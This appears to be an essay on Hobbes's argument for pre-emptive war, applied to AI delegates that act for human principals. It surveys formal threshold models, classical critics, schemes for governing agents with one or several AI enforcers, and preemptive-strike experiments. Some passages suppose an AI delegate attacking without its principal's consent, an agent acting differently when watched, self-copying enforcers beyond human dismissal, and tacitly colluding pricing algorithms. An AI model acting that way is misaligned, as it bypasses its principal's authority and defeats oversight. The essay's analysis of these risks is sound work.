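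Dam starts with the most favourable case for striking, where the located agent is a known aggressor that will attack at every later step. The agent has a 90% chance of surviving any step in which nobody attacks it. The aggressor's attacks succeed 99% of the time and the agent's own strikes 90% of the time. With two steps after the current one, and if no unseen agent acts, the agent is present at the start of 2.63 steps on average if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, so striking gains it about 0.72 of a step.

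Dam then derives a threshold for the probability that an unseen agent acts. Below it, striking is better whatever else the agent believes. The threshold is m / (m + a(n − 1)), where m is the advantage of striking if no unseen agent acts, a is the chance of getting through a quiet step, and n is the number of later steps. It is 0.445 over two later steps, 0.398 over six and 0.039 over two hundred. Above the threshold, striking may still be better, but the agent can no longer show this from what it knows about the aggressor, because some beliefs about the unseen agents favour another choice. The exception is an agent that knows every alternative to striking would destroy it.

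The threshold falls so far over two hundred steps because the agent is fragile. With a 10% chance of perishing even in a quiet step, it cannot gain more than about eight steps by striking, however long the period, but an unseen helper might keep it alive for nearly all two hundred. If Dam rules out help, the thresholds for two, six and two hundred steps become 0.471, 0.473 and 0.474. The threshold of 0.039 therefore depends on the possibility of a helper who could make the agent almost certain to survive each step.

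Distance also affects the threshold. The figures with help assume that unseen agents can respond by the next step. If they needed five steps, the threshold over six steps would rise from 0.398 to 0.768, because an attacker would gain most of the benefit of striking before anyone could respond. Such delays are plausible between stars but much less so between delegates on the same network.

Dam obtains these thresholds by imagining unseen agents that destroy the aggressor, help the agent if it has held back and attack it if it has struck. A sovereign does much the same openly. An agent that thought someone was fairly likely to act this way would have a reason to hold back even before a sovereign existed.

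But unseen agents might also make striking the safer choice. In another of Dam's examples, the agent faces a neighbour that will not attack it, while a strong enemy it has not seen is preparing to. If the agent strikes its harmless neighbour, it reveals itself to a second, weak enemy, which attacks it first and usually fails. The strong enemy, which can attack only once, now thinks the agent is less likely to be there when its attack arrives, so it attacks someone else. On average, the agent is present at the start of 4.87 of the seven steps if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing. Dam concludes that the results do not support recommending any course.

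## Critics who deny that insecurity leads to general war

In most of the formal models, a party can only wait or strike. Hobbes's eighteenth-century critics thought that frightened people had other choices, or that people without a government would have little reason to fear one another. Later critics focused on his comparison of people in the state of nature to sovereign states, which have no common power over them but are often at peace. These objections matter for delegates because a delegate resembles a person in some ways and a state in others.

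### Montesquieu on flight

The French political writer Montesquieu, in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), agreed with Hobbes that people without a society would be afraid, but he expected them to run away. Each would think himself weaker than everyone else, so nobody would dare to attack, and peace would be the first law of nature. Montesquieu thus denies premise 2 (equal hope) and premise 5 (anticipation). He also thought that ruling over others was too complicated an idea for them to think of. In time, noticing that their fear was mutual would bring them together. Hobbes would expect this discovery to have the opposite effect, since a stranger who is visibly afraid may be about to strike.

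Adding flight to the assurance game shows when Montesquieu would be right. The payoffs used earlier were 4 if both wait, 3 for striking alone, 1 if both strike, and 0 for waiting while the other strikes. Suppose a party can also flee and get 2 whatever the other does. Waiting is then best if the chance of an attack is below one half, and fleeing is best if it is higher, so fear never makes striking the best choice. If flight is worth only 1.5, striking is best when the chance of an attack is between one half and three quarters. If flight is worth less than 1, nobody has a reason to flee, and Hobbes's argument is unaffected.

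Hobbes's best reply is that fleeing usually does very little good. A farmer who flees loses his crop, and in a crowded country he only runs into other strangers. A delegate could flee by cutting itself off from other delegates, but then it could no longer buy, sell or negotiate for its principal.

Montesquieu himself accepted much of this reply when he wrote about states. According to Terrel's *Hobbes*, an entry in a dictionary of Montesquieu's thought, Montesquieu at first denied that defence necessarily requires attack. By 1748 he held that a state's defence sometimes does, when attacking is the only way to stop another state from destroying it. But he thought citizens don't need to attack each other because they can go to court. This is close to Hobbes's view, since the court performs the sovereign's role.

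### Rousseau on the passions of society

Hobbes had pointed out that people lock their doors and travel armed. Montesquieu answered that they do so because society has given them reasons to attack and to defend themselves, so their habits don't show how people who have never lived in a society would behave. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, the Genevan philosopher, built a much larger argument on this point.

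Rousseau, in *A Dissertation On the Origin and Foundation of the Inequality of Mankind* (1755), argued that Hobbes had given natural man many passions that only society produces. Without society, he thought, people would want food, sleep and sex, and would have no property or reputation to protect. Pity would make them reluctant to hurt others, and someone driven away from one tree could go to the next. Rousseau therefore rejects premise 3 (competition), because he denies that natural people would often want the same thing. His account also weakens premise 4 (diffidence), because people who rarely meet have little reason to distrust each other.

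Hobbes can reply that he was asking what people like his readers would do if their government disappeared, as it had in the English Civil War, rather than describing the earliest humans. Such people would keep the passions that society had given them. In *On Silviya Lechner*, a reply to critics of *Hobbesian Internationalism*, Lechner points out that Hobbes's state of nature is densely populated and its inhabitants deal with one another regularly. In *De Cive*, Hobbes plainly presents a thought experiment, asking readers to imagine people who had sprung from the earth fully grown, like mushrooms.

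Rousseau's own history supports this reply. In the *Dissertation*, people eventually enclose land, some become rich, and the rich and the poor fight over property until they set up governments. Rousseau called this period a horrible state of war. So he and Hobbes largely agree about people who have property but no government. The principals of AI delegates would have property.

Rousseau made a different objection in *Fragments of an Essay on The State of War*, written in the mid-1750s. He argued that war is a lasting relation, and that natural individuals have no lasting relations because their interests and dealings constantly change, so they may fight but can't be at war. This contradicts premise 6 (standing war). He also ridiculed the idea that anyone could gain by destroying the human race, since a conqueror who killed everyone would have nobody left to serve or admire him. But Hobbes's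 anticipation requires only mastering others, and people would resist slavery as well as death.

Rousseau held that real war is a relation between states. He argued that nature limits how large and strong a person can become, but a state is artificial and can always grow. Because a state's strength is relative to its neighbours', it is not safe until it is stronger than all of them. Rousseau rejected Hobbes's account of individuals but kept something very like it for states. His reasoning would also apply to AI delegates that can add copies of themselves and computing power, since they have no natural size either.

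### Locke on peace without a sovereign

The English philosopher John Locke thought that Hobbes had confused the state of nature with the state of war. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), Locke defines the state of nature as people living together according to reason, with no common superior to judge between them. In his account, war begins only when someone uses force against another person or declares a plan to do so. He thought the two conditions differed as much as goodwill and mutual assistance differ from malice and mutual destruction.

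Locke also disputes premise 6, though his disagreement with Hobbes is partly about words. Hobbes counted people as being at war if they were ready to fight and had no assurance of peace, while Locke required a hostile act or a declared intention to commit one. Hobbes would therefore say that two neighbours who have never harmed each other but sleep with weapons at hand are at war, and Locke would disagree. They also differed about what such neighbours would do next. Locke thought reason taught people not to harm one another, and that anyone in the state of nature could punish those who did. If most people behave this way, a stranger's mere presence is not a reason to strike him.

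Locke's own examples show how easily this peace could end. He says that it is lawful to kill a thief who has not hurt his victim or shown any intention of killing him, because the victim has no reason to suppose that someone who would take away his liberty would not take everything else once he had him in his power. This is anticipation, except that Locke requires the other person to have used force first. Locke also says that where there is no judge, even the smallest quarrel is apt to end in war, and that a war once begun continues until the aggressor offers peace and reparation. If quarrels keep starting and rarely end, the number of people at war will grow even if most people are reasonable. Locke said that avoiding this condition was one great reason for people to form a political society, although he didn't think they should submit to an absolute ruler.

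The philosopher Gregory Kavka made a related point, which Quintaneiro (2023) quotes in *A Revised Hobbesian Argument for Conflict Among Humans*. People judge others partly by their past behavior. If everyone is willing to fight but years pass with hardly any fighting, even timid people will stop being afraid and go back to work. Hobbes therefore has to show that a state of war would involve a good deal of actual violence before he can conclude that life in it would be poor and short.

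Hobbes could answer that someone with a peaceful past may only be waiting for the right moment to attack. This argument is weak for people, who have trouble hiding hostility for decades. It is stronger for an AI agent that knows its record is being watched, or that has just received new instructions or a software update, because its past conduct may then be a poor guide to what it will do.

### Disagreement as the cause of war

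Abizadeh (2011), in *Hobbes on the Causes of War*, defends Hobbes against the charge that he thought people were ruthless egoists, but gives fear a smaller role in causing war. On Abizadeh's reading, the primary source of war is disagreement. People are so touchy about their standing that they take a different opinion as a sign of contempt, and become angry enough to risk their lives fighting over trifles. If this is right, premises 3 to 5 (competition, diffidence and anticipation) leave out the main cause of war.

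The text gives this reading some support. Hobbes wrote that people fight over trifles such as a different opinion, which he counted as a "sign of undervalue" toward them or their family, friends, nation or profession. Abizadeh (2020), in *Glory and the Evolution of Hobbes's Disagreement Theory of War*, adds that *Leviathan* dropped an earlier argument that traced war mainly to vain people who want to dominate others, leaving a sensitivity to contempt that nearly everyone shares.

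A remedy aimed only at fear would therefore miss much of the problem. Convincing a man that his neighbour will not attack him does nothing about the insult he thinks the neighbour has given him. Making intentions visible could even do harm if it showed people how little others thought of them. Abizadeh's sovereign instead settles what the most disputed words mean, keeps disagreement out of public view, and suppresses subversive doctrines. It also makes people more afraid of death so that they care less about glory, because on this account people who feel too safe may be more dangerous than people who are afraid.

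A defender of the usual reading can point to Hobbes's translation of the Greek historian Thucydides, in which Athenian ambassadors explain that their city expanded its rule "chiefly for fear, next for honour, and lastly for profit". Bull (1981), in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, thinks Hobbes followed this order and treated fear, meaning a rational expectation of future insecurity, as the main motive.

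The two readings can be combined. The threshold models require a few people who will attack whatever happens, and these could include people who have taken offence. Abizadeh's reading would then make the models' predictions more pessimistic. If anyone can take offence, people who were harmless can become attackers, so the attackers are not a fixed minority whom the others might learn to recognise. Fear would still spread the fighting to people whom nobody had insulted.

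Even if delegates were not touchy, their principals would be. A delegate could avoid some quarrels by making a deal without passing on what each side had said about the other. It could also carry out an insulted principal's revenge more competently than the principal would. Protecting delegates from surprise attack would not prevent such revenge, but a sovereign could still deter it with punishment.

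Lechner also makes disagreement central, but expects less violence from it. People have different aims and no common standard for judging between them, so they get in each other's way. The result is frustrating but need not be war, and Lechner counts the internet as a state of nature in this sense. Delegates without a sovereign might likewise spend more time blocking one another's plans than breaking into one another's systems.

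### Why states manage without a sovereign

Hobbes thought that kings face each other in the "posture of gladiators", but that their subjects still escape the misery of the state of nature. Grewal, in *The Domestic Analogy Revisited* (2016), observes that Hobbes compared states to people when describing the problem but not when solving it, since he never proposed a sovereign over kings. If equally insecure states can do without a sovereign, premise 8 (the sovereign) may be false for people as well.

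Bull, a theorist of international relations, attributes the difference to premise 1 (equal vulnerability). Anarchy is intolerable for people because anyone can kill anyone, but states are harder to destroy. Bull cites the philosopher Spinoza, who wrote that a person has to sleep, often falls ill and finally grows old, while a state can arrange a defence that does not depend on any one member. He also cites Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who held that war is always a succession of blows, with time to think again between them, and that even defeat can be temporary. States are also unequally vulnerable. Between the world wars Canada was far safer than Belgium, and great powers have generally been safer than small ones.

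Bull considered whether nuclear weapons had removed this difference, since one nuclear attack could destroy a whole people. He noted that they had not pushed states towards a world government. The superpowers became more cautious and worked out rules for arms control and avoiding crises, while each remained ready to destroy the other. Vulnerability alone therefore does not favour striking first. Ellsberg's work on missiles suggests that much depends on whether the victim can still retaliate.

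The political philosopher Charles Beitz described more fully what the comparison requires in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). He argued that it holds only if states are the sole actors, the weakest can defeat the strongest, each can run its internal affairs independently of the others, and none can rely on the others to follow rules without a superior power to enforce them. He thought international relations met none of these conditions. Companies and officials with interests in several countries put pressure on governments, states differ enormously in power, and no government can manage employment or inflation without some cooperation from others. States also keep many agreements, on matters from postal services to trade, without a world police force.

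Beitz gave equal power a second role in Hobbes's argument, which is to help explain why covenants are weak (premise 7). If everyone is equally vulnerable, whoever cooperates first risks being destroyed. A much stronger party can go first safely, because it will survive even if the others do not follow. Inequality can therefore make it easier to start cooperating, if the strong party wants to.

Hobbes has two good replies. First, agreements about the post and trade show little about what states do when they fear for their survival. Bull concedes that the logic Hobbes described still underlies the system, although it becomes fully visible only in a crisis. *Are Hobbesian States as Passionate as Hobbesian Individuals?* (2023) quotes a late dialogue in which Hobbes allowed that "mutual fear may keep them quiet for a time", until one side sees an advantage. Second, Hobbes used states only to illustrate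 his argument. If states get by without a sovereign because they are hard to kill, premise 1 would lead us to expect that. Bull's and Beitz's objections count heavily against applying Hobbes to states, but much less against what he said about people.

### Whether a delegate is more like a person or a state

A delegate would share several features that set states apart from individual people. It would not sleep or grow old, and it might survive an attack that destroyed part of it. Delegates could be as unequal as states, if some people can pay for better models or more computing power. They would also trade constantly, which would give most of them something to lose from a war.

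But each delegate acts for a human, whom an enemy might kill or threaten even if it could not destroy the delegate. Jaede (2015), in *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought*, counts a conquered state's ability to recover among the reasons why Hobbes found the state of nature more bearable for states than for people. After an invasion, the subjects can form a state again or join another. A delegate and its principal resemble a state with one subject, and if that subject dies, the delegate has nobody left to protect.

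Hobbes's argument that the subjects of kings escape the misery of war also depends on a state having many subjects, who can farm, build and trade with each other safely behind its guarded frontier. A principal with a delegate gets almost everything he needs from other people, who have delegates of their own, so each of his purchases is like trade between states. If delegates were in the posture of gladiators and had no government over them, their principals could suffer much of that misery.

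States also face restraints on going to war that a delegate may lack. *Are Hobbesian States as Passionate as Hobbesian Individuals?* argues that for Hobbes a state's fear is not just its ruler's fear. A sovereign has to work with the passions his people already have, and needs enough of them behind him to fight a war effectively. Charles I of England failed to win enough support and lost. Stanley Hoffmann, whom Jaede cites, noted that subjects also no longer have a duty to obey a state that leads them into a war of extermination. A principal could likewise dismiss a delegate that gambled with his life. But a delegate needs at most one person's consent to attack, with no army to raise or nation to win over. If it thinks it has only seconds to strike first, it may not wait for that consent.

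## Critics who deny that a sovereign is the remedy

Other critics accept that people without a government would be in danger, but deny that Hobbes's sovereign would make them safe. They argue that an absolute ruler could be worse than the neighbours he was supposed to control, that people who cannot trust each other's promises could never put him in power, or that a weaker government would be enough.

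### Polecats and lions

Locke thought people in the state of nature would be unsafe because each would judge his own quarrels. They would favour themselves and their friends, and anger would make them punish too harshly. In section 13 of the *Second Treatise* he calls civil government the proper remedy, but he objects that an absolute monarch is only a man who also judges his own quarrels, and that his subjects have nobody to appeal to. In section 93 he mocks the idea that people would submit to such a ruler for safety, when they take care to avoid harm from polecats and foxes but "are content, nay, think it safety, to be devoured by lions". Locke concluded that an absolute monarch is still in the state of nature with his subjects and keeps all its liberty after they have given theirs up.

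Locke also wrote that it is worse to be at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others than at the mercy of 100,000 separate men. The earlier example of a party with 100 neighbours shows where this is right. If each neighbour has a 1% chance of killing him, his total risk is about 63%. A sovereign who stopped all the neighbours but had a 20% chance of killing all his subjects would make each of them much safer. But he would also raise the chance that everyone dies from almost zero to 20%. His subjects should accept him if they care only about their own survival, but might not if they care whether anyone survives.

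Hobbes replied in chapter 18 of *Leviathan* that human life always has some inconvenience, and that the worst any government does to its people in general is hardly noticeable beside the miseries of civil war. He repeated the point in chapter 20. As Jones and Tian point out in *Hobbes's Lesser Evil Argument for Political Authority*, he conceded that monarchs ruin subjects to enrich their favourites and that commonwealths often execute innocent people. One of his examples is King David, who had his loyal subject Uriah killed in battle so that he could take Uriah's wife. Hobbes held that David wronged God but not Uriah, because Uriah had authorised whatever David did. On Jones and Tian's reading, the argument works only if the evils of the state of nature are far greater than those of government.

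Hobbes also expected a monarch to show some restraint, because a king cannot be rich or secure if his subjects are poor and weak. An AI enforcer might not need prosperous subjects, or any subjects at all.

The reply is weak because it compares bad government with no government, when Locke was proposing limited government. In *Getting past Hobbes*, Cohen starts from premises that Hobbes and Locke plausibly shared and argues that the risks of absolute authority outweigh its benefits. To answer this argument, Hobbes has to show that a limited government would collapse into civil war.

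### How frightened people could set up a sovereign

Hobbes held that covenants without the sword are only words (premise 7), yet his sovereign comes from a covenant that people make before anyone can enforce it. Mimica, in *Kavka's Theory on Hobbesian State of Nature and of a Satisfactory State*, asks how people can make this covenant if contracts in the state of nature oblige no one.

Hobbes says little about how people would choose a sovereign. Mikelman (2014), in *Electing the Leviathan*, finds only two passages on it in *Leviathan* and reconstructs three steps from them. First everyone agrees to accept whoever gets the most support, then they vote, and finally they all authorise the winner, including those who voted against him. Hobbes doesn't explain how people who each want to rule could agree on one of them.

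Jean Hampton answers that people can choose a ruler without relying on promises. As Zenzinger explains in *Critical Notice*, people may be in a prisoner's dilemma whenever they meet, but getting out of the state of nature is a coordination problem. Everyone gains from agreement, but people disagree about which agreement is best. Each would most like to be sovereign himself, but would rather have someone else as sovereign than nobody. Hampton suggests that they could solve this problem with a series of ballots. Everyone votes for himself in the first. People with no chance of winning then switch to a tolerable candidate who might win, until somebody has a majority. After that, anyone who refuses to submit faces the combined strength of the ruler and everybody who has submitted.

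Mikelman points out that Hampton doesn't say what would make a candidate worth supporting. The political theorist Russell Hardin thought it hardly mattered which candidate people chose, since people are roughly equal and the important thing is to settle on someone. Mikelman argues that voters should look for the person best able to keep the peace. Following Hardin's advice would be reckless with AI enforcers, because they could differ greatly in what their developers had trained them to do, and people might not be able to replace them.

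Winning an election also doesn't give the ruler any power. He needs police, and although everyone wants criminals caught, each would rather someone else took the risk. Hampton compares this to David Hume's example of neighbours who would all benefit from draining a meadow. Suppose there are three neighbours and the work takes two. A neighbour who expects exactly one of the others to dig has a reason to join in, because otherwise the meadow stays wet. Someone might likewise join the police if he thought his help would be decisive, but in a large population few people would have grounds for thinking so.

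Zenzinger's main objection is to Hampton's claim that the war happens because some people are short-sighted. Such people could not see past the current round of voting, so they would not understand a series of ballots. Only prudent people could choose a sovereign, and they would have to force the others to obey. But if there are enough prudent people to do that, there may be enough to keep the peace without a sovereign.

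In Zenzinger's example, mutual cooperation is worth 3 to a prudent person and mutual fighting 1, and prudent people cooperate only when they recognise each other. Zenzinger counts some strangers twice in the calculation. With the error corrected, prudent people who recognise each other half the time will fight strangers only if more than half the population is short-sighted. If they recognise each other 70% of the time, that threshold rises to 64%, and the remaining 36% or fewer would have to police all the short-sighted.

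This is a serious problem for Hampton, but less so for an account based on fear. In an assurance game, far-sighted people may attack because they are unsure of one another, and the same people can follow a series of ballots. Starting a government is also easier than starting a general peace. Peace without a government requires nearly everyone to hold back, whereas a large group can begin to protect its members while the aggressors are still outside it. The group's growth then gives others a reason to join. Hobbes noticed this when he wrote that the reputation of power is itself power, since it attracts people who need protection.

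Delegates would have an easier start in one respect, because governments already exist. The difficulty would be keeping those governments stronger than the delegates.

### Whether the sovereign has to be absolute

Hobbes wanted a ruler whom no law could bind. He argued that if a ruler's power has limits, someone must judge whether he has exceeded them. A judge who can punish the ruler is the real sovereign. If the judge's power has limits too, someone else must judge him, and so on until there is someone whose power is unlimited.

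Hampton's 1986 chapter *The failure of Hobbes's social contract argument* denies that Hobbes's conclusion follows from his premises, which it does not dispute. According to *Hampton's justificatory strategy* (1993), she finds the flaw in his claim that nobody can give up the right of self-defence. If that claim is true, each subject has to judge whether obeying would endanger his life, and the ruler has power only while enough subjects decide that it would not. Subjects who can make that judgment have not fully given up the right to govern themselves. Hampton's alternative is a ruler with limited power who serves the people as their agent, rather than owning them as a master owns slaves. Hobbes's contemporary Richard Cumberland had already complained that Hobbes offered gifts to kings with one hand while the other "plunges a dagger into their very hearts".

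Hobbes could reply that the right to resist is narrow. Jones and Tian note that in his theory a person facing execution may resist, even if guilty, but people who are not themselves threatened may not resist on his behalf. A tyrant who killed only a few people at a time would then be fairly safe. But people who watch the ruler kill an innocent neighbour may reasonably expect to be next, and by Hobbes's own reasoning about anticipation, they should act before they are attacked.

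Kavka traces Hobbes's absolutism to false beliefs about how societies work. Without them, Kavka thinks, Hobbes's principles support a limited right of revolution and a liberal state that redistributes some wealth. Redistribution fits a theory about fear because, as Cohen notes, Hobbes did not require anyone to refrain from taking other people's goods when his survival depended on it. A state that lets people starve therefore gives them a reason to attack their neighbours.

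Hampton's argument depends on the ruler needing his subjects' help. An AI enforcer might copy itself instead of recruiting police. This would solve the problem of giving the sovereign power, but people could no longer dismiss it by refusing to cooperate. Hampton's reason for thinking an absolute sovereign impossible would no longer apply, and Locke's warning about lions would be more serious than for any human king.

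### Nozick's protection agencies

Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how a state could arise without a social contract. He began with Locke's state of nature, where everyone may punish people who violate their rights. Some people are too weak to do this, and private punishment leads to feuds. Neighbours therefore form associations whose members all come to help when one of them calls. Being always on call is inconvenient, especially if some members are quarrelsome, so some people form agencies that sell protection to the rest. Each agency forbids its clients to fight one another, because otherwise it would have to fight on both sides.

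Eventually, clients of two protection agencies have a dispute, and the agencies disagree about who is right. If they fight and one of them usually wins, the loser's clients change agencies. If each wins close to its own base, people move or switch until each agency has its own territory. If the two are evenly matched, they agree to obey a common court to avoid constant fighting. In all these cases, nearly everyone in an area ends up under one system. Nozick thought this would happen because protection, unlike most other products, loses much of its value when someone else has better. The second-best agency is not much use to its clients in a dispute with a client of the best one.

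A few people still enforce their rights on their own. The dominant agency forbids them to punish its clients by methods it considers unreliable, and because no one else is strong enough to impose such a ban, it now has a monopoly. Nozick argued that it must compensate these independents for the disadvantage, and that the cheapest way to do so is usually to protect them too. The agency has then become a minimal state without anyone having planned it.

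On this account nobody has to trust everyone else's promise, so the problem of instituting a sovereign disappears. But an agency that beats the others in battle looks much like a conqueror, even if it has customers. The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard objected in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State* (1977) that no actual state had arisen in Nozick's way. He also thought that if an agency may use force against people merely because their methods are risky, there is almost no limit to the force it may use. Such an agency would be doing what Hobbes called anticipation, as a frightened person does by attacking first. Nozick's account is more convincing when evenly matched agencies accept a common court, since neither has conquered the other, although the independents still have not consented.

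The charge of conquest is a problem for Nozick, who wanted to show that a state could arise without violating anyone's rights, but not for Hobbes. According to Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2019* (2019), Hobbes considered a covenant with a conqueror just as valid as a peaceful one, because people act from fear in both cases, and he thought the sovereign got the same powers either way.

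Something like a market for protection already exists online. In November 2026, Google reported that attackers had used an AI system to find and exploit software flaws with no human involved, and promoted its own AI defence service in the same announcement. Croucher, in *The Internet Is Hobbes's Nightmare, Now With AI*, connects this to Hobbes's view that people owe allegiance to a sovereign only while he can protect them. Principals might likewise choose delegates by asking which company could best defend them. If Nozick is right, the strongest company would then attract the most clients and become stronger still, unless its rivals could match it. Baronchelli expects several platforms to survive with no common court. That could happen if they refused to let their agents deal with each other, since they would then have few disputes to settle.

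### One enforcer or several

The essay *Lev-AI-athan* discusses proposals for a single AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that would stop anyone from using AI to cause a catastrophe. In one version, the first group to build a sufficiently advanced AI uses its lead to prevent everyone else from deploying a dangerous one. The essay compares this to Bertrand Russell's argument after the Second World War that the United States should enforce its monopoly on nuclear weapons. In another version, the major powers pool their AI systems under a common authority. The essay also considers a world of many smaller AI rulers, each governing its own community, which might fight until one prevailed.

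A developer that tried to take control by getting ahead of its rivals could provoke a preventive war, since they would have a reason to attack it while they still could. If the major powers created the enforcer together, none of them would have that reason to attack, but they would have to agree on who controlled it.

An enforcer meant to prevent first strikes, rather than punish them afterwards, would also have to watch delegates closely enough to see an attack coming. Delegates would know their principals' health, money and plans, so the enforcer would be watching the principals too. Croucher warns that an online sovereign with the power to identify all users and give orders to all platforms would be "the surveillance state perfected". Croucher instead favours enforceable rules among states with democratic safeguards, routine cross-border seizures of criminal servers, and defences as fast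 as the attackers.

Croucher's own evidence suggests that this would be hard to achieve. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime has 84 parties, but a newer United Nations treaty has only three of the 40 ratifications it needs. Police in nine countries recently seized 235 servers in a joint operation against malware, but attackers typically turn a newly discovered flaw into a weapon in under 24 hours, while companies can take 30 to 60 days to fix a critical one. Seizing servers may deter greedy attackers, but it does little for a frightened party that expects the first strike to destroy it.

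Baronchelli would model the governance of AI agents on a market, where different institutions hold different powers, instead of giving control to a single sovereign or to a handful of platforms that each rule their own agents. One reason is that some harms have no offender for a sovereign to punish. Baronchelli cites a simulated market in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating. In another experiment, a population of AI agents came to strongly prefer one name for something even though no agent showed the preference on its own. A person harmed by such a pattern would need an institution with the authority to change the rules, because a police force built to stop attacks would be little help.

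### Whether divided powers lead back to war

Hobbes argued in chapter 18 of *Leviathan* that the powers of government are useless when separated. A ruler who gives up control of the army can't enforce his courts' judgments, and one who gives up the power to raise money can't pay the army. Hobbes blamed the English Civil War on the belief that the King, the Lords and the Commons shared these powers. According to Cohen, Hobbes thought that people want liberty mainly as a means to other things, and that they want to stay alive more than they want liberty. So if dividing authority makes civil war more likely, they should reject it, however much freedom it would give them.

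But if the powers are useless apart, an institution that holds only one of them would struggle to start a war. A court without soldiers cannot attack an army, and an army paid by a parliament cannot fight for long without its support. In 1642 the King and Parliament each claimed control of the militia, and each raised its own troops and money. The American Civil War was also fought between governments with their own territory and forces, not between a president and a court. Both cases suggest that the danger comes from several bodies each holding all the powers needed to fight. Platforms that each made and enforced the rules for their own agents would be in that position. Baronchelli's institutions would not, as long as none of them could attack without the others.

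Hobbes would still ask who settles a dispute between the institutions. One answer is what Cohen calls a normative order, in which everyone treats certain shared rules as final on condition that others do too. *Exorcising Hobbes's Ghost* reviews a book by the legal scholar Daryl Levinson that applies a similar idea to constitutional and international law, treating the state as subject to law instead of as its source. No higher power forces a government to obey its constitution. If it obeys, this is partly because officials and soldiers expect one another to do so. They are therefore also in an assurance game, and an official who suspects that another branch is about to seize power has a reason to act first. Dividing power still leaves mutual fear, but among a few institutions, which are easier to watch than billions of delegates.

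Divided enforcers could also fail to act. Suppose that three institutions must all agree before anyone can stop an attacking delegate, and that each independently has a 5% chance of failing to do its part. The chance that at least one fails is about 14%, compared with 5% for a single enforcer. Suppose also that each independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, and that they can abuse their joint power only if all three are corrupt. The chance of that is one in 8,000. People would be somewhat less safe from attacking delegates but far safer from abuse by the enforcers. This advantage would shrink or disappear if all three institutions ran on the same AI model, since one flaw could then corrupt them all. Baronchelli makes a similar point about markets, where millions of participants can behave like a handful if they think alike.

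Waiting for three institutions to agree would also take time. Automated trading contributed to the Flash Crash of May 2010, which Baronchelli describes, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. An attack between delegates could be over sooner. To keep both speed and divided power, one institution could suspend a delegate at once, but the others would have to approve anything permanent. Even a short suspension would leave the delegate's principal undefended, so the institution that ordered it would have to protect him until the others decided.

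## Experiments with people who can strike first

Researchers have recreated the state of nature in laboratories, with money in place of lives. Typically, two strangers sit at separate computers, and each can destroy most of the other's money before the other does the same. Unlike historians, the researchers can control what an attacker gains. If attacking always leaves the attacker poorer, greed cannot explain why people attack, which leaves fear and spite as the main explanations.

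### The preemptive strike game

In *The Preemptive Strike Game* (2013), Dora Simunovic, Nobuhiro Mifune and Toshio Yamagishi describe the simplest game of this kind. Two players each start with 1,500 yen and see a button on the screen. If neither presses it before time runs out, both keep all their money. The first to press pays 100 yen, destroys 1,000 yen of the other's money and disables the other's button. The attacker therefore ends with 1,400 yen, 100 less than if neither had pressed, and the victim ends with 500. The players know nothing about each other and play only once, so they have nobody to take revenge on and no reputation to build.

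About half the players pressed the button. Some of them might have wanted to finish with nearly three times as much as the other person. To test this, the researchers ran a version in which only one player had a working button. That player could still pay 100 yen to make the other lose most of their money, but had no attack to fear. Only one of the 26 players in this position pressed the button.

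This experiment comes close to testing the question that Hobbes left unclear, whether people would attack each other if hardly any of them were aggressors. Half of the players attacked, even though hardly any of them were aggressors. But they had not seen the results of the one-button version and may have greatly overestimated how common spiteful people were, so the experiment does not show what people would do if they knew that everyone else was harmless.

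*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated the game with smaller possible losses, using 176 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. Each student started with 1,000 yen, pressing cost 100, and the victim lost 500. The instructions avoided words such as "attack" and "opponent". This time 34 students (19.3%) pressed. Afterwards, the students rated how worried they had been that the other player would press first. Those who pressed averaged 5.5 on a seven-point scale, and the rest averaged 3.7.

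People who have just attacked a stranger have a reason to say they were afraid, so the students' answers to another question are better evidence of why they attacked. The researchers asked the students how satisfied they would be with peace and with a successful attack. Five of the 176 would have been happier with the attack, and all five had attacked. Of the other 29 attackers, 17 would have preferred peace and 12 liked the two outcomes equally. About one in seven attackers therefore seemed to enjoy attacking, although the motives of the 12 are unclear.

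The researchers had also divided the students into two groups, according to whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. Students attacked members of their own group and members of the other at the same rate, 19.3%, although people often favour their own group even when membership means this little. The 2013 experiments had found similar rates, 29% and 32%. The players feared anyone who could hurt them, even someone in their own group.

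### Groups and hope

In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (2016), Mifune, Hizen and colleagues put teams of three into the game. They expected people to fear a team more than one person, and so to attack teams more often. They recorded 50 decisions by individuals or teams in each of four situations. Their test statistics imply that 42% of individuals attacked another individual and 34% attacked a team, while 44% of teams attacked another team and 72% attacked an individual.

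The result is odd because each member of a team stood to lose the same 400 yen as a person playing alone. Mifune and colleagues suggest that teams may have noticed that one opponent could cost their members a total of 1,200 yen. Or teams may have expected lone players to attack out of fear, though lone players did not. If the second explanation is right, the teams attacked because they wrongly thought a weaker opponent was frightened enough to strike first. Hobbes argued that the weak can threaten the strong by joining together, but in this experiment the teams were already the stronger side and were more likely to attack.

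Other experiments with the game tested which emotions lead people to strike. When researchers raised the risk of being attacked, people struck more often, but the feeling of fear had no consistent effect. Hope did have a consistent effect, and people who first recalled a hopeful experience attacked less often than people who recalled a frightening or happy one. Feeling frightened mattered little, which fits Hobbes's definition of fear as foresight of harm.

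### Whether the strikers were making a mistake

Waiting is the better choice in this game if the other player also waits, and whether they do depends on what they expect. Simunovic, however, describes waiting as clearly better. The threshold formula from the formal models gives the probability of an attack above which striking has a higher average payoff than waiting. The table applies the formula to each version of the game, assuming that if both players press, each is equally likely to be first.

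| Experiment | Starting money (yen) | Loss if attacked (yen) | Striking pays above | Share who struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues (2013), first study | 1,500 | 1,000 | 18% | about 50% |
| Simunovic and colleagues (2013), second study | 1,500 | 1,000 | 18% | about 30% |
| Mifune and colleagues, one against one | 500 | 400 | 40% | 42% |
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | 1,000 | 500 | 33% | 19% |

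In the first 2013 study, the attackers' fear was justified because so many other players shared it. Half the players attacked, so striking was worth 1,175 yen on average and waiting 1,000. In the 2017 experiment, too few people attacked to justify striking, which was worth about 861 yen, compared with 904 for waiting. Most of the 34 attackers had paid to protect themselves from a danger that was smaller than they thought.

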